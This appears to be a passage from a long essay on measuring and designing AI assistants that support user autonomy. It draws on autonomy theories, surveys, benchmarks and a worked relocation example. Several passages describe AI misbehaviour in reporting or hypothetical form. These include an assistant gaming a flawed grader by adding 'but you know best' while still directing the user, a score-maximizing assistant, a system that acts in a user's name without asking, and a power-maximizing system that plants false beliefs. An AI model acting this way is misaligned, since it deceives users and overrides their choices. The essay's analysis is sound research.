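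In the negotiation experiment *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants tried the AI system as an adviser, a coach and a delegate that negotiated for them. Delegation produced the highest welfare, but 107 people said they would choose the adviser if they played again, compared with 47 for the delegate and 37 for the coach. Some wanted to keep control, but others thought the adviser worked well, so a preference for advice is not always a preference for autonomy.

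### Sunstein's choice engines

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped popularize nudging, thinks AI systems can steer people and still respect their autonomy. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein 2026) proposes "Choice Engines" that would help people overcome missing information and biases that lead them to harm their future selves. Because people care about different things, an engine would personalize its help and leave them a high degree of freedom to choose. An engine for the user who bets might rank a night out above a betting site on Fridays and do nothing on other days. Sunstein recognizes that self-interested designers could use such engines to exploit people, and he calls for legal safeguards. He also warned in *Brave New World?* (2024) that the engines might have biases of their own.

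Brendan McCord replies in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that the greatest danger comes from engines that work. John Stuart Mill compared people's mental and moral powers to muscles, which grow stronger only with use. A woman who accepts a good engine's advice on one car loses nothing important. If she accepts its advice on every major decision for ten years, she can still refuse it at any time, but may no longer be able to tell when she should. The better the engine gets, the more sensible it is for her to defer, and the less practice she gets at deciding for herself. McCord cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work but 17% worse in exams without it.

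McCord also asks who decides what a person would choose if she were well informed and free from bias. The engine has to classify each of her habits as a preference or a mistake. Over time, its recommendations may shape what she wants, until her wants match the recommendations and nobody can tell which came first. Koralus similarly thinks the case for nudging foreshadowed the temptation to let a new technology rule us.

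Sunstein has a good reply to the first objection. People have limited attention, and someone who leaves her car insurance to an engine has more time to think about whether to move to another city. By Mill's argument, she needs to practise making choices, but she doesn't need to make every choice unaided. Without an engine, she would still face options arranged by somebody else, often a company that profits from her mistakes.

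An engine could also give her practice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment in which chess players received one of two kinds of help. Players who were shown which move to make did better on that move, but made more mistakes and took longer on the unaided moves that followed. Those who were told only that a position needed careful thought improved less on the immediate move, but also played better afterwards. A choice engine could tell a user that a clause in a lease deserves attention and let her work out whether to accept it.

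This reply succeeds only if the developer also scores the engine on how well users choose without it. Otherwise the engine, like an assistant that maximizes correct responses, scores highest by naming the best move every time.

McCord's question about who sets the standard is harder to answer. The answer is fairly clear for the user who bets, because she said on the Sunday what she wanted the assistant to help her resist. But an engine that ranks jobs or cities usually has to infer what its user would want, so it should show her what it gave more weight to, such as salary over distance from her friends, and let her change the weights or see the list unranked.

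## Checking which account a measure of autonomy assumes

A developer who wants to know whether an engine, a question or a block has helped users govern themselves will often borrow an existing measure. The people who build these measures don't always say which account of autonomy they have in mind. A good way to find out is to look for someone who would score high on the measure but count as having little autonomy under a rival account.

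A survey question that asks users how comfortable they are with a decision fits an endorsement account best. Hill's Deferential Wife would say she was very comfortable. An endorsement theorist could accept that result, but Stoljar would object that a false norm explains her comfort, and Oshana would ask what her husband could do if she changed her mind. The question may also give a low score to a user who is responding well to reasons, because someone who has thought carefully about a move and knows what she will lose may be quite uncomfortable with it.

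The developer should also check whether the number measures a person's attitudes, a conversation, an assistant's replies or someone's circumstances. An assistant can reply perfectly without changing the user's life, so a score for its replies doesn't show whether the user's circumstances changed.

### Asking people why they act

Psychologists who work on self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, often measure autonomy by asking people for their reasons. Ryan and James Connell introduced the Relative Autonomy Index in *Perceived Locus of Causality and Internalization* (1989), a study of schoolchildren. It distinguishes four kinds of reason. External reasons concern rewards, punishments and other people's demands. Introjected reasons concern guilt, shame or pride. Identified reasons are about what a person finds important, and intrinsic reasons are about interest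 or enjoyment. The usual formula is:

Index = 2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Suppose the user in the relocation request rates four reasons for moving from 1 to 7. She gives 2 to "My partner would be angry if I didn't", 3 to "I would feel guilty if I didn't", 7 to "His career matters to me" and 4 to "I'd enjoy living there". Her index is (2 × 4) + 7 − 3 − (2 × 2) = 8, on a scale from −18 to 18.

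Like the endorsement score *E*, the index depends on how she regards her own motives and places no limit on what she may value. Her score would drop if her partner's anger were her main reason, so the index detects pressure that she feels and acts on. But it misses power that she doesn't mind, so a woman who could never leave her husband, but who is proud to serve him and enjoys it, could score close to the maximum. This limitation could matter a great deal in Bangladesh and Chad, where development economists have used versions of the index to study women's autonomy.

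A single total also hides conflict between a person's reasons. Someone who rates every reason 7 scores 0, as does someone who rates every reason 1, although the first person is torn and the second hardly cares. An assistant ought to treat them differently, so it would help to report the four ratings as well as the total.

### Three conditions in 1.5 million conversations

An assistant's developer seldom has survey answers, but it does have conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

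The first condition belongs to the version of reasons-responsiveness that requires people to respond to the reasons that actually exist. The other two, which concern her values, are closer to Watson's theory. They are also content-neutral, because Sharma and colleagues think people must discover their values for themselves and an assistant shouldn't supply them.

The Deferential Wife would probably meet all three conditions, since she accepts that women are men's equals and lives by the values she holds. A user who believed that women matter less than men would be harder to classify, because her belief could be a false claim about reality, which would fail the first condition, or a value, which may be authentically hers. Sharma and colleagues recognize a similar ambiguity about judgments of people's character, which they treat as claims about reality or about value depending on the case.

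Sharma and colleagues also say that someone can be empowered within the limits of any situation. A prisoner, one of their examples, might understand his position and act on his own values, but on Oshana's account he does not govern his life. They present this as only one dimension of empowerment, so they need not disagree with Oshana. But a developer who used their definition as a complete autonomy objective would give the assistant no reason to help a user get her name on a lease.

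The definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities, so losing a skill counts as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A theorist who thinks people must exercise their own judgment would worry more about a user who could no longer plan a move without help, even if every plan suited her.

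The researchers applied the definition by having Claude models rate the conversations, so that nobody had to read them. A small model filtered out conversations that were hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings they were compared with, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

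One conversation seldom shows what a user values or what she did afterwards, so the ratings mostly describe the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. According to Anthropic's summary, severe potential for distorted value judgments appeared in 1 in 2,100, and severe potential for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

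The ratings do not quite match the definition. For value judgments and actions, they depend largely on how much a user hands over to Claude. A user who lets Claude make most of her decisions gets a severe rating for action, even if Claude knows her values and follows them perfectly. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not disempowering in itself, but their ratings are closer to the view that people should make their own judgments. The ratings also cover only deference to the assistant. In the relocation request, an assistant might get a worse rating if it wrote the resignation letter, because it would be taking over a decision that involves the user's values, but her years of deferring to her partner would not count.

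The researchers did look for signs of what had happened to users, such as regret about a message Claude had drafted. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. They found no cases of distorted value judgments. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may not return to the conversation to say so.

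In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received an above-average share of thumbs-up, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or accepted value judgments that weren't theirs, but it was still above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

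A thumbs-up is a crude measure of endorsement, which helps explain why it disagrees with a measure that requires accurate beliefs. Someone who thinks Claude has confirmed that her colleagues are spying on her may be very grateful. The comparison is limited because people who rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, a developer who treated approval as evidence of autonomy would have missed most of what this study was designed to find.

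### Six behaviours in HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants instead of observing users. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately by acting in her environment, and covers six behaviours that should support it. A language model wrote the simulated requests, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour. Another model marked the replies of 25 assistants by deducting points from ten. The six behaviours fit several accounts of autonomy.

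| Behaviour | Reply that scores well | Closest account | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for the most important missing detail | Endorsement, since it serves whatever the user wants | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Goes along with the user's unusual value | Content-neutral endorsement | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out an error the user didn't ask about | Response to actual reasons | 39.6% |
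| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | Response to reasons through one's own judgment | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | Causally relational, since the help builds skills | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines a close relationship and explains why | Substantive, since it assumes a view about good relationships | 33.0% |

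In the test of value manipulation, a user might care intensely about palindromes and have to choose between them and money. The assistant scores well if it helps her pursue palindromes and badly if it steers her towards the money, so the test rewards content-neutrality. An assistant meant to help her respond to reasons might at least ask whether she had noticed how much money the palindromes would cost her.

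However, this is an easy test of neutrality. Sturgeon and colleagues avoided political and religious values, partly because these involve difficult trade-offs between different people's interests, and hardly anyone has moral objections to what they used instead, such as palindromes. An assistant could respect those values and still keep arguing with a Pirzadi woman who wanted to study at home, so a high score is weak evidence that it would be neutral about values people care about.

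The test of social boundaries assumes much more. A user asks the assistant to be, for example, her boyfriend or financial adviser, and describes the benefits. The assistant loses points if it agrees, promises something it can't do, or fails to mention its limits and the danger of emotional dependence. Correcting a false belief about what a chatbot can do would support her autonomy on a reasons-responsive account. But if she understands exactly what the assistant is and still wants it as a companion, a tester who marks it down for agreeing has to think that such a relationship is bad for her or would damage her agency. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that others may disagree, especially about systems designed as companions.

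The choice of account affects how one interprets changes in scores between models. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored between 89% and 94% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A developer with a substantive view would call that a serious decline, but one with a content-neutral view would first want to know how many points the newer models lost for misleading users and how many they lost only for agreeing to users' requests.

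An endorsement theorist could also dispute the test of important decisions. Its simulated users ask the assistant to decide for them, say they will act on its answer, and give a reason such as stress. If a user wholeheartedly wants to delegate the choice, the theorist could say the assistant should make it.

An average across the six behaviours therefore combines conflicting accounts of autonomy. Anthropic's models had the highest average of any developer's but the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. xAI's models scored 52.0% on that behaviour but had the lowest score for leaving important decisions to users, at 17.8%. Which developer ranks highest depends partly on how much weight each account gets. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends reporting several dimensions of agency separately, including whether repeated help leaves a user more or less able to act alone.

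Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating their benchmark as a leaderboard or a "score to be maximized". An assistant trained to maximize its score on the benchmark might learn to ask a clarifying question in every reply, even when users have already explained what they want.

The researchers also compared the automated marks with the judgments of 468 people, who assessed 900 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the automated judge's agreement with the average human score was 0.583, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.320. The researchers tended to side with the automated judge when they looked at its disagreements with people, and suggested that the raters may have lacked expertise or spent too little time.

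That may explain some of the disagreement. But people who read a reply refusing to be someone's boyfriend may also disagree about what supports her agency, and more time wouldn't necessarily make them agree. Other language models agreed with the automated judge more closely than people did, but they were all applying the same rubric, so their agreement is little evidence that the rubric is right.

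In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) adapted these tests for ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. On average, the models showed the desirable behaviours in 72.7% of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in 45.8%. We can't tell from these figures whether models have improved since 2025, because the format changed. The new tests run for up to six turns, and the simulated user tries to make the assistant fail.

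In a case from the wider benchmark, a user was choosing between a stable job and an offer in another city, further from her family and friends. GPT-5.6 Terra first helped her compare them. When she grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it told her to turn down the offer, and later admitted that it had sounded too certain. The researchers treat this as a failure because the assistant replaced her decision with its own. On an endorsement account, it matters whether she wanted someone else to decide or was just tired of conditional advice.

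Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also caution that passing a test of agency support does not show that users become more autonomous. A developer would have to follow users over time to find out whether they do.

### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that depends mainly on circumstances. It scores a person's power by how many possible goals she could attain, and how reliably. The AI system does not try to find out which goals she actually has. For each goal, let *v* be the probability that she would attain it if she tried. With their preferred setting, her power in bits is:

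*P* = log2(sum of *v*²)

If the user were certain to succeed whether she chose to keep her job or to move, her power would be log2(2) = 1 bit. If she had four possible goals but only an even chance of attaining whichever one she chose, the sum would be 4 × 0.5² = 1 and her power would be log2(1) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives the system a reason to prefer a few reliable options to many uncertain ones. The system also has a reason not to offer so many options that she starts making mistakes.

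Like the lowest-control score, this one does not rise with contentment. But it depends on the person as well as the outside world, because it uses a model of how she behaves, including her habits. If she would give way to her partner even when she wanted to stay, her probability of staying falls.

Defenders of rival accounts would object to how the measure counts goals. A later version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives a similar formula from axioms, one of which makes power independent of which goals a person can attain. If the designer listed a hundred arrangements of meals as separate goals, Raz's man in the pit would have log2(100), or about 6.6, bits of power. The user who could choose between her job and the move would have 1 bit, even if her job is vital in Wall's sense. A designer can avoid this result by listing goals differently,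 but has to decide which differences between goals are important.

The 2025 paper also warns that such a system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain their goals. For example, it might tell each of two neighbours that the other was more cooperative than he was. This could increase the neighbours' power, but both would become more disempowered under Sharma and colleagues' definition.

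### Human ratings and the true self

People's judgments influence what assistants learn as well as how testers score them. In a common method of training, a preference model learns to predict which replies people favour, and the assistant learns to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model with 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model picked the best from larger and larger sets of them. The share of disempowering replies among its picks stayed about the same. The preference model therefore did not strongly favour disempowering replies, although users' thumbs-up ratings had suggested that users do, and it did not select against them either.

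The automated grader in that test was unreliable. It sometimes gave different marks to two replies with identical advice because one added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained on such a grader's marks could learn to add the phrase and keep giving orders.

A developer might try to do better by asking people directly whether a user's choice was really her own. Experiments on how people think about the "true self" suggest that the answers would not be content-neutral, even though the question doesn't mention what she chose.

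George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported three studies in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In the first, people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. In the second, these judgments depended on the observer's own values, so liberals and conservatives could disagree about which behaviour came from the true self.

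The third study tested whether people always locate the true self in feelings rather than beliefs. Some participants read about Mark, a Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Others read about a secular Mark who believes that homosexuality is acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. Participants' judgments about Mark's true self depended on their own moral views. They tended to choose the part of him they approved of, whether it was a feeling or a belief.

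Later work suggests the general tendency is widespread. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, found it even among Americans with a low opinion of other people, and found it about as strong in samples from Russia, Singapore and Colombia as in the United States. These studies asked about the true self, and people might answer differently if asked about autonomy, although "Was this choice really her own?" is a very similar question.

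An invented example shows how such ratings could change an objective. Two users think equally carefully about whether to move. One decides to follow her partner and the other decides to keep her job. A hundred raters judge whether each choice was the user's own. Of these raters, 75 approve more of keeping the job and 25 approve more of moving. Raters say yes 80% of the time for the choice they prefer and 60% for the other.

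| User's choice | Yes from the 75 who prefer staying | Yes from the 25 who prefer moving | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her job | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Moves with her partner | 45 | 20 | 65 |

The choice to keep the job gets ten more votes than the choice to move, although both users reflected equally well. Training an assistant to increase this rating would reward it for steering users towards keeping their jobs. Its developer would have written a content-neutral objective but ended up with a mild version of a strong substantive one, whose values depended on which raters were recruited. If most of the raters had preferred moving, training would have rewarded the assistant for encouraging women to follow their partners.

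Recruiting equal numbers from each side would remove the gap in this example, but it would not help with values that nearly all the raters share. In Frankfurt's adoption case, for instance, most people might see the mother's true self in her love for her child, and give her a lower rating if she gave the child up after careful thought.

A developer can test whether ratings of autonomy depend on what the user decides by giving raters matched conversations in which the user reflects in the same way and gives equally good reasons, but reaches opposite decisions. If the ratings differ, the raters are responding to the decision itself. The developer should also ask raters what they think the user ought to have done, and compare the ratings of those who gave different answers. Narrower questions may help too, such as whether the assistant left out a fact that counted against its advice. Language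 models used as judges need the same test, since they may have learned from people to rate the decision.

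## Scoring one request under every account and combining the results

A developer who can't choose between the accounts might score each possible response under every account and then combine the scores. To try this on the relocation request, suppose that the user's employer has just started to allow remote work, that she doesn't know this yet, and that only her partner's name will be on the new lease.

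The table scores five responses from 0 to 10. The scores are illustrative rather than measured, and a careful reader could set most of them a point or two higher or lower.

| Response | What the assistant does | Endorsement | Reasons | Strong substantive | Social position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Writes the letter and the plan | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Ask | Writes both, and asks one question about what she would like to do in the new city | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
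| Inform | Gives her facts and arguments against resigning first, then writes both if she still wants them | 6 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Withhold | Puts off the letter and steers her towards keeping her job | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Arrange | Writes both and, without asking, finds her paid work and contacts in the new city | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Ask scores highest for endorsement because the user gets everything she requested and has a chance to mention any doubts. Comply scores a point less because the assistant assumes that she endorses her habit of deferring. Arrange gets only 4 because she has endorsed nothing the assistant does in her name.

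Inform scores highest for reasons, since knowing about remote work may help the user realize she can move without resigning. Withhold gets 3 because the assistant pushes her towards a conclusion without helping her see why it might be right.

The strong substantive scores are based on the earlier ban on doing something only because one's partner wants it. Withhold gets 8 because it delays a servile choice, though it doesn't change her motive. Comply gets 0. Arrange falls in between because she still moves for her partner but will have her own work and friends.

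Arrange gets 9 for social position because her own income and contacts would make it easier to refuse or leave her partner. Withhold gets 4 because she keeps her salary for now, but the assistant has taken control of her letter.

An endorsement theorist would therefore choose Ask, and a reasons theorist would choose Inform. A strong substantive theorist would choose Withhold, and someone who defines autonomy by social position would choose Arrange. None of them would choose Comply, because Ask scores higher on all four accounts. But that assumes the user doesn't mind the question. If she had told the assistant to stop questioning her, Ask might score 6 for endorsement, and Comply would then be the best response on that account.

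### Four ways to combine the scores

The next table combines the same scores in four ways. The first column of results shows each response's plain average. The second shows its lowest score, for a developer who wants to avoid doing very badly on any account. The third gives endorsement 60% of the weight and divides the rest equally among the other three scores. Ask, for example, gets 0.6 × 8 + (0.4 ÷ 3) × (5 + 2 + 3), or about 6.1. The last column excludes any response that scores below 5 for endorsement and shows the plain average for each of the others.

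| Response | Equal average | Lowest score | Endorsement at 60% | Average if endorsement is at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3.00 | 0 | 4.9 | 3.00 |
| Ask | 4.50 | 2 | **6.1** | 4.50 |
| Inform | 5.25 | 3 | 5.6 | **5.25** |
| Withhold | 4.25 | 2 | 3.2 | Excluded |
| Arrange | **5.75** | **4** | 4.9 | Excluded |

Arrange has both the highest average score and the highest minimum score across the accounts. A developer who picked the response with the highest average or the highest minimum, perhaps to be fair to every account, would end up with an assistant that applies for jobs in a user's name without asking her.

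Small changes in the weights can change which option leads. If endorsement's weight rises from 25% and the rest is still divided equally, Arrange leads until endorsement reaches 40%. Inform then leads until about 45%, and Ask leads after that. Withhold wins only if the strong substantive account has more than half of the weight.

Even "equal" weights depend on how the developer lists the accounts. Frankfurt's and Christman's theories differ enough to have separate columns. If each had its own column with the endorsement scores above, the average would cover five columns, and Arrange and Inform would tie at 5.4.

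Arrange's 9 for social position is also open to challenge. A scorer who counted the assistant's own power over the user might give it a 6, which would lower its average to 5, below Inform's 5.25. The result also depends on the cut-off for endorsement. Lowering it from 5 to 4 would readmit Arrange, which would then win. Raising it to 7 would leave only Comply and Ask.

A developer who is free to choose how the scores are combined could decide on a response first and then find a rule that supports it. To prevent this, the developer should fix the rule before anyone scores the responses, and try it on many requests. If the rule averages the scores, a system that optimizes hard can make up for ignoring what a user wants by doing extremely well on another account, so it will favor whichever account is easiest to score well on.

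### If her deference is a religious commitment

In an otherwise identical case, the user belongs to a faith that teaches women to follow their partner's lead. She has thought about this for years, has read its critics, and can explain why she accepts it.

Her endorsement is no longer in much doubt, so Comply might rise from 7 to 9 on that account. Ask stays at 8 because asking her would reveal less. Inform might fall to 5 because arguing against a commitment she has already examined is more intrusive. Withhold might fall to 1 and Arrange to 2.

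The scores under the reasons account depend on which version the developer uses. If it matters only that she reasons well from her own beliefs, Comply could rise from 3 to 6 and Ask from 5 to 6. If she has to respond to the reasons that actually exist, the assistant would need a view about whether her religion is true. Inform can stay at 8 under either version, because years of religious reflection would not have told her about her employer's new policy.

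The strong substantive scores stay the same if the objective forbids deference whatever its motive. The social position scores also stay the same. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter of a book on algorithmic systems, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe two of Marina Oshana's examples that explain why. Oshana's "angel of the house" has chosen a subservient marriage after reflection and finds it wholly gratifying, and her values don't come from society teaching her that she is inferior. But she has no say in important family decisions and has none of the skills or connections she would need to change her situation. In the other example, a person joins a monastic order that controls every part of life. Oshana thinks neither person is autonomous, however well the choice fits their deepest values.

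With the new scores and the first version of the reasons account, Comply scores highest when endorsement has 60% of the weight, with about 6.5 to Ask's 6.3. Inform has the highest minimum score, and the highest average among responses that score at least 5 for endorsement. But Arrange still has the highest equally weighted average, at 5.25, although its endorsement score has halved. An assistant that used this average would therefore treat the two women the same way, without needing to find out why either of them defers.

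### Theories that already combine the accounts

Several philosophers have argued that autonomy has more than one part, so there can be a better reason to combine accounts than avoiding a choice between them. *How Progressive are Multidimensional Accounts of Autonomy?* (Marway 2024) sets out three dimensions that Catriona Mackenzie distinguishes. Self-determination concerns a person's freedoms and opportunities. Self-governance is the ability to make choices that fit her practical identity, roughly the conception of herself that makes her life seem worth living. Self-authorization means that she answers for her own reasons and trusts and respects herself, and that other people recognize her as someone who makes her own decisions.

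The dimensions affect one another. For example, a woman with few job opportunities may come to distrust her own judgement. Mackenzie (2021), in *Relational autonomy*, suggests that distinguishing the dimensions could resolve the disputes between procedural and substantive theories, and between theories that define autonomy only by a person's mind and those that also include her circumstances.

Penczek (2024), in *Autonomia osobowa z perspektywy relacyjnej teorii autonomii Catriony Mackenzie*, explains that Mackenzie's theory has seven conditions across the three dimensions, and that their importance depends on the purpose and scope of the assessment, which may cover a person's whole life, one area of it or a single decision. So Mackenzie doesn't propose weighting them equally. Marway gives the examples of medicine, where competence matters most, and democratic citizenship, where people need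 plentiful opportunities. The same person could therefore count as autonomous for one purpose and not for another.

On this theory, a person can partly make up for a shortfall in one condition by doing better on others. Penczek thinks Mackenzie regards shortfalls in self-governance as the hardest to make up for. That counts against Arrange, which scores well on the user's circumstances but poorly on whether she endorses what happens.

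Mackenzie's theory would also change the columns. It has no strong substantive dimension, so a developer might replace that column with one for self-authorization. Ask would probably score well in the new column, because it treats the user as someone with plans of her own, and Arrange would score badly. If Ask scored 8, Inform 5 and Arrange 3, Ask would have the highest average at 6, followed by Inform at 5.5 and Arrange at 5.25.

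Penczek argues that to judge particular decisions, the theory needs another condition, which is that the decision fits the person's practical identity. Suppose the user has always thought of herself as an engineer, has good judgement, and resigns one evening because she is tired of discussing the move. She might meet all seven conditions, but her resignation letter would still not express who she is. The missing condition matters for an assistant because most requests concern a single decision.

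In *Taking the Measure of Autonomy* (2018), Suzy Killmister instead divides autonomy into self-definition, self-realisation, self-unification and self-constitution. A person does well on self-definition if her beliefs, values and goals are coherent. Self-realisation concerns turning deliberation into intentions and intentions into actions, and self-unification concerns whether what she does fits what she values. Self-constitution concerns how far she takes on commitments at all, and sets a minimum for being autonomous.

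According to Mitchell-Yellin's review of the book, this theory implies that the deferential wife has high local autonomy, because her few commitments fit together and she acts on them, but low global autonomy, because she takes on so few. It also implies that she is in a double bind, since she can increase either kind only by reducing the other.

This is a serious problem for a system that tries to maximize both global and local autonomy. Suppose the question in Ask leads the user to decide that she wants to study architecture. She now has a commitment of her own, which raises her global autonomy. But it may clash with her commitment to do whatever her partner prefers, which would lower her local autonomy. The system would need a way to weigh gains in one against losses in the other.

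Killmister's theory is clearer about which methods an assistant may use. According to Marway, Killmister supports giving people information to correct their false beliefs, but accepts nudges that involve some deception only if the person already has a commitment that allows it. The assistant could therefore tell the user about remote work, but could not secretly steer her towards keeping her job unless she had in effect agreed to such treatment.

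Marway welcomes both theories but finds them too individualistic, partly because remedies aimed at individuals leave social structures unchanged. The table has the same limitation, since every response in it changes something for one user and none would affect employers in the new city who won't hire women with children.

Rubel, Castro and Pham try to avoid choosing between Christman's theory and Oshana's. Their "ecumenical" view holds that autonomy involves both procedural independence, including competence and some degree of authenticity, and substantive independence, including decent options and freedom from other people's arbitrary power. They treat authenticity as evidence rather than as strictly necessary. If a person would feel alienated from her own values on reflection, that is a sign that something in her circumstances may be wrong.

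On one view, the rival theories largely agree about which treatment is wrong. For example, Oshana says that a woman whose oppressive upbringing has taught her to be subservient lacks autonomy because she has no real power to live differently. Christman says that she probably lacks it because she would feel alienated from her values if she reflected on how she acquired them. Both can say that someone has wronged her.

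Rubel, Castro and Pham's harder case is Oshana's "would-be surrendered woman", who is rich, educated and professionally successful but longs to defer to a controlling partner. Oshana counts her as autonomous and Christman doesn't. They argue that Oshana and Christman still agree on the morally important facts, which are that nobody is constraining her and that she is alienated from the life she leads.

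This is a good reason to think a developer can write rules against deceiving or coercing users without first settling on an account. It helps much less with choosing an objective. If the would-be surrendered woman asked an assistant to increase her autonomy, the facts on which Christman's and Oshana's theories agree wouldn't determine how it should respond. An assistant built on Christman's theory might help her live as she longs to, while one built on Oshana's would consider her already autonomous and might warn her against giving up her independence.

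### Should anyone add these scores?

One objection to all such proposals is that the accounts describe different things that share a name. Wagner and Heinrichs (2024), in *Four notions of autonomy*, distinguish several meanings of the word and warn about the pitfalls of using them side by side. If endorsement and control over a lease are different goods, adding their scores gives a meaningless total, like adding a flat's floor area to its distance from the station, even though both matter to a tenant.

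Knutzen describes three positions on whether autonomy is one concept or several. A monist thinks one concept of autonomy is privileged. An unstructured pluralist thinks "autonomy" is a label for a collection of concepts with nothing deeper to unify them. Knutzen prefers a structured pluralism, on which the concepts are distinct but fit together in one theory, and he makes people's capacity to respond to reasons central to that theory. His view implies that a developer should work out how the concepts are related before weighting them.

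Mackenzie rejects the idea that the three dimensions are separate concepts. According to Penczek, she argues that we should keep the single term because autonomy has an important role in many social and moral practices, and should accept that the concept has several dimensions. This is a reasonable defence of the word, but it doesn't supply a common unit of measurement. Arrange scores four points lower than Ask on endorsement and six points higher on social position, and the concept of autonomy doesn't determine whether the gain outweighs the loss.

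Choosing the response with the highest minimum score avoids adding scores together, but it still assumes that a 4 for endorsement is about as bad as a 4 for social position. Discarding a response when another does better on every account is the only comparison that needs no common scale. In the original table, this removes Comply and leaves the other four.

The objection therefore seems right about the totals, but a developer can still use the separate scores to see what each response would sacrifice. The scores for Arrange, for example, show that the response would do a lot for the user's independence but that the user probably wouldn't stand behind it. The obvious remedy, which a developer wouldn't see from the average, is to offer her the same help and let her decide.

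### Maximizing or securing a minimum

Developers could also require only that a user has enough of each dimension of autonomy, instead of seeking the best response. Mackenzie's theory requires a minimum on every dimension, which varies with context. Killmister's self-constitution also sets a minimum, and Friedman's threshold sets one for endorsement.

Suppose the developer leaves out the strong substantive account and accepts any response that scores at least 5 for endorsement, 3 for reasons and 2 for social position. Comply, Ask and Inform all pass. The assistant could then choose among them on other grounds, such as which is closest to what the user asked for, and might comply by writing the letter. Maximizing a weighted total of the original scores could never lead to Comply, because Ask always scores higher.

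Minimums also limit how much a high score on one account can make up for a low score on another. Arrange's 9 for social position can't offset its 4 for endorsement.

However, the result depends heavily on where the developer sets the minimums. If the minimum were 4 under every account, only Arrange would pass, and if it were 5, no option would. Doing nothing would be unreasonable in that case, so the developer has to say which minimum to relax.

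Marway says that Mackenzie would offer someone who falls below a minimum support that helps her govern herself, without demanding a particular choice, and would treat her with respect whether or not she is autonomous. Penczek adds that, for Mackenzie, poor external conditions alone don't justify denying that someone is autonomous. Rubel, Castro and Pham also think that others should respect the actions of people who lack procedural independence, since those people may still have the basic capacity for self-government, as adults generally do. On these views, falling below a minimum could justify offering the user help with the lease but not holding back her letter.

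### Who should choose the account?

Someone has to decide which accounts to include and how much of each is enough. A developer has to make some of these decisions, because an assistant needs default behavior. But developers have commercial interests, and one company's view of autonomy could affect millions of people who have never heard of that view.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, offer an alternative in *Positive Alignment*. They argue that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but recognize that this could become paternalistic if a system has hidden values and pushes users towards them for their own good. They therefore want users and communities to decide which goals a system pursues. They call it "consented guidance" when a user authorizes the system to help bring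 her immediate actions into line with her higher-order goals, and "technocratic imposition" when someone else defines or enforces those goals. A user may also prefer a system that just follows instructions.

This proposal has clear advantages for the relocation request. If the user had asked the assistant to challenge her before big decisions, Inform would be something she had asked for. If she had asked for help becoming financially independent, the assistant could look for work for her in the new city with her permission, which would remove much of the objection to Arrange.

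However, the proposal favors one of the accounts. Helping people act on their higher-order goals is close to what Frankfurt's theory would recommend, so a developer who adopts consented guidance has already made endorsement the deciding test. Default settings could also make the user's choice a formality. A developer could test this by randomly assigning each user a default of either following instructions or questioning big decisions. If nearly everyone keeps their default, the developer has in effect chosen for them.

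The harder problem is that a deferential user may write a deferential aim. Suppose she tells the assistant, "Help me put my partner first, and remind me when I'm being selfish." Her partner might even have dictated this. When she later says that she would miss her job, an assistant that follows this aim would treat her reluctance as a passing impulse and her deference as the higher-order goal. It might answer that her partner's career matters more. It would be working against one of the few wishes she had expressed for herself, whereas an assistant that simply did as she asked would not have opposed it.

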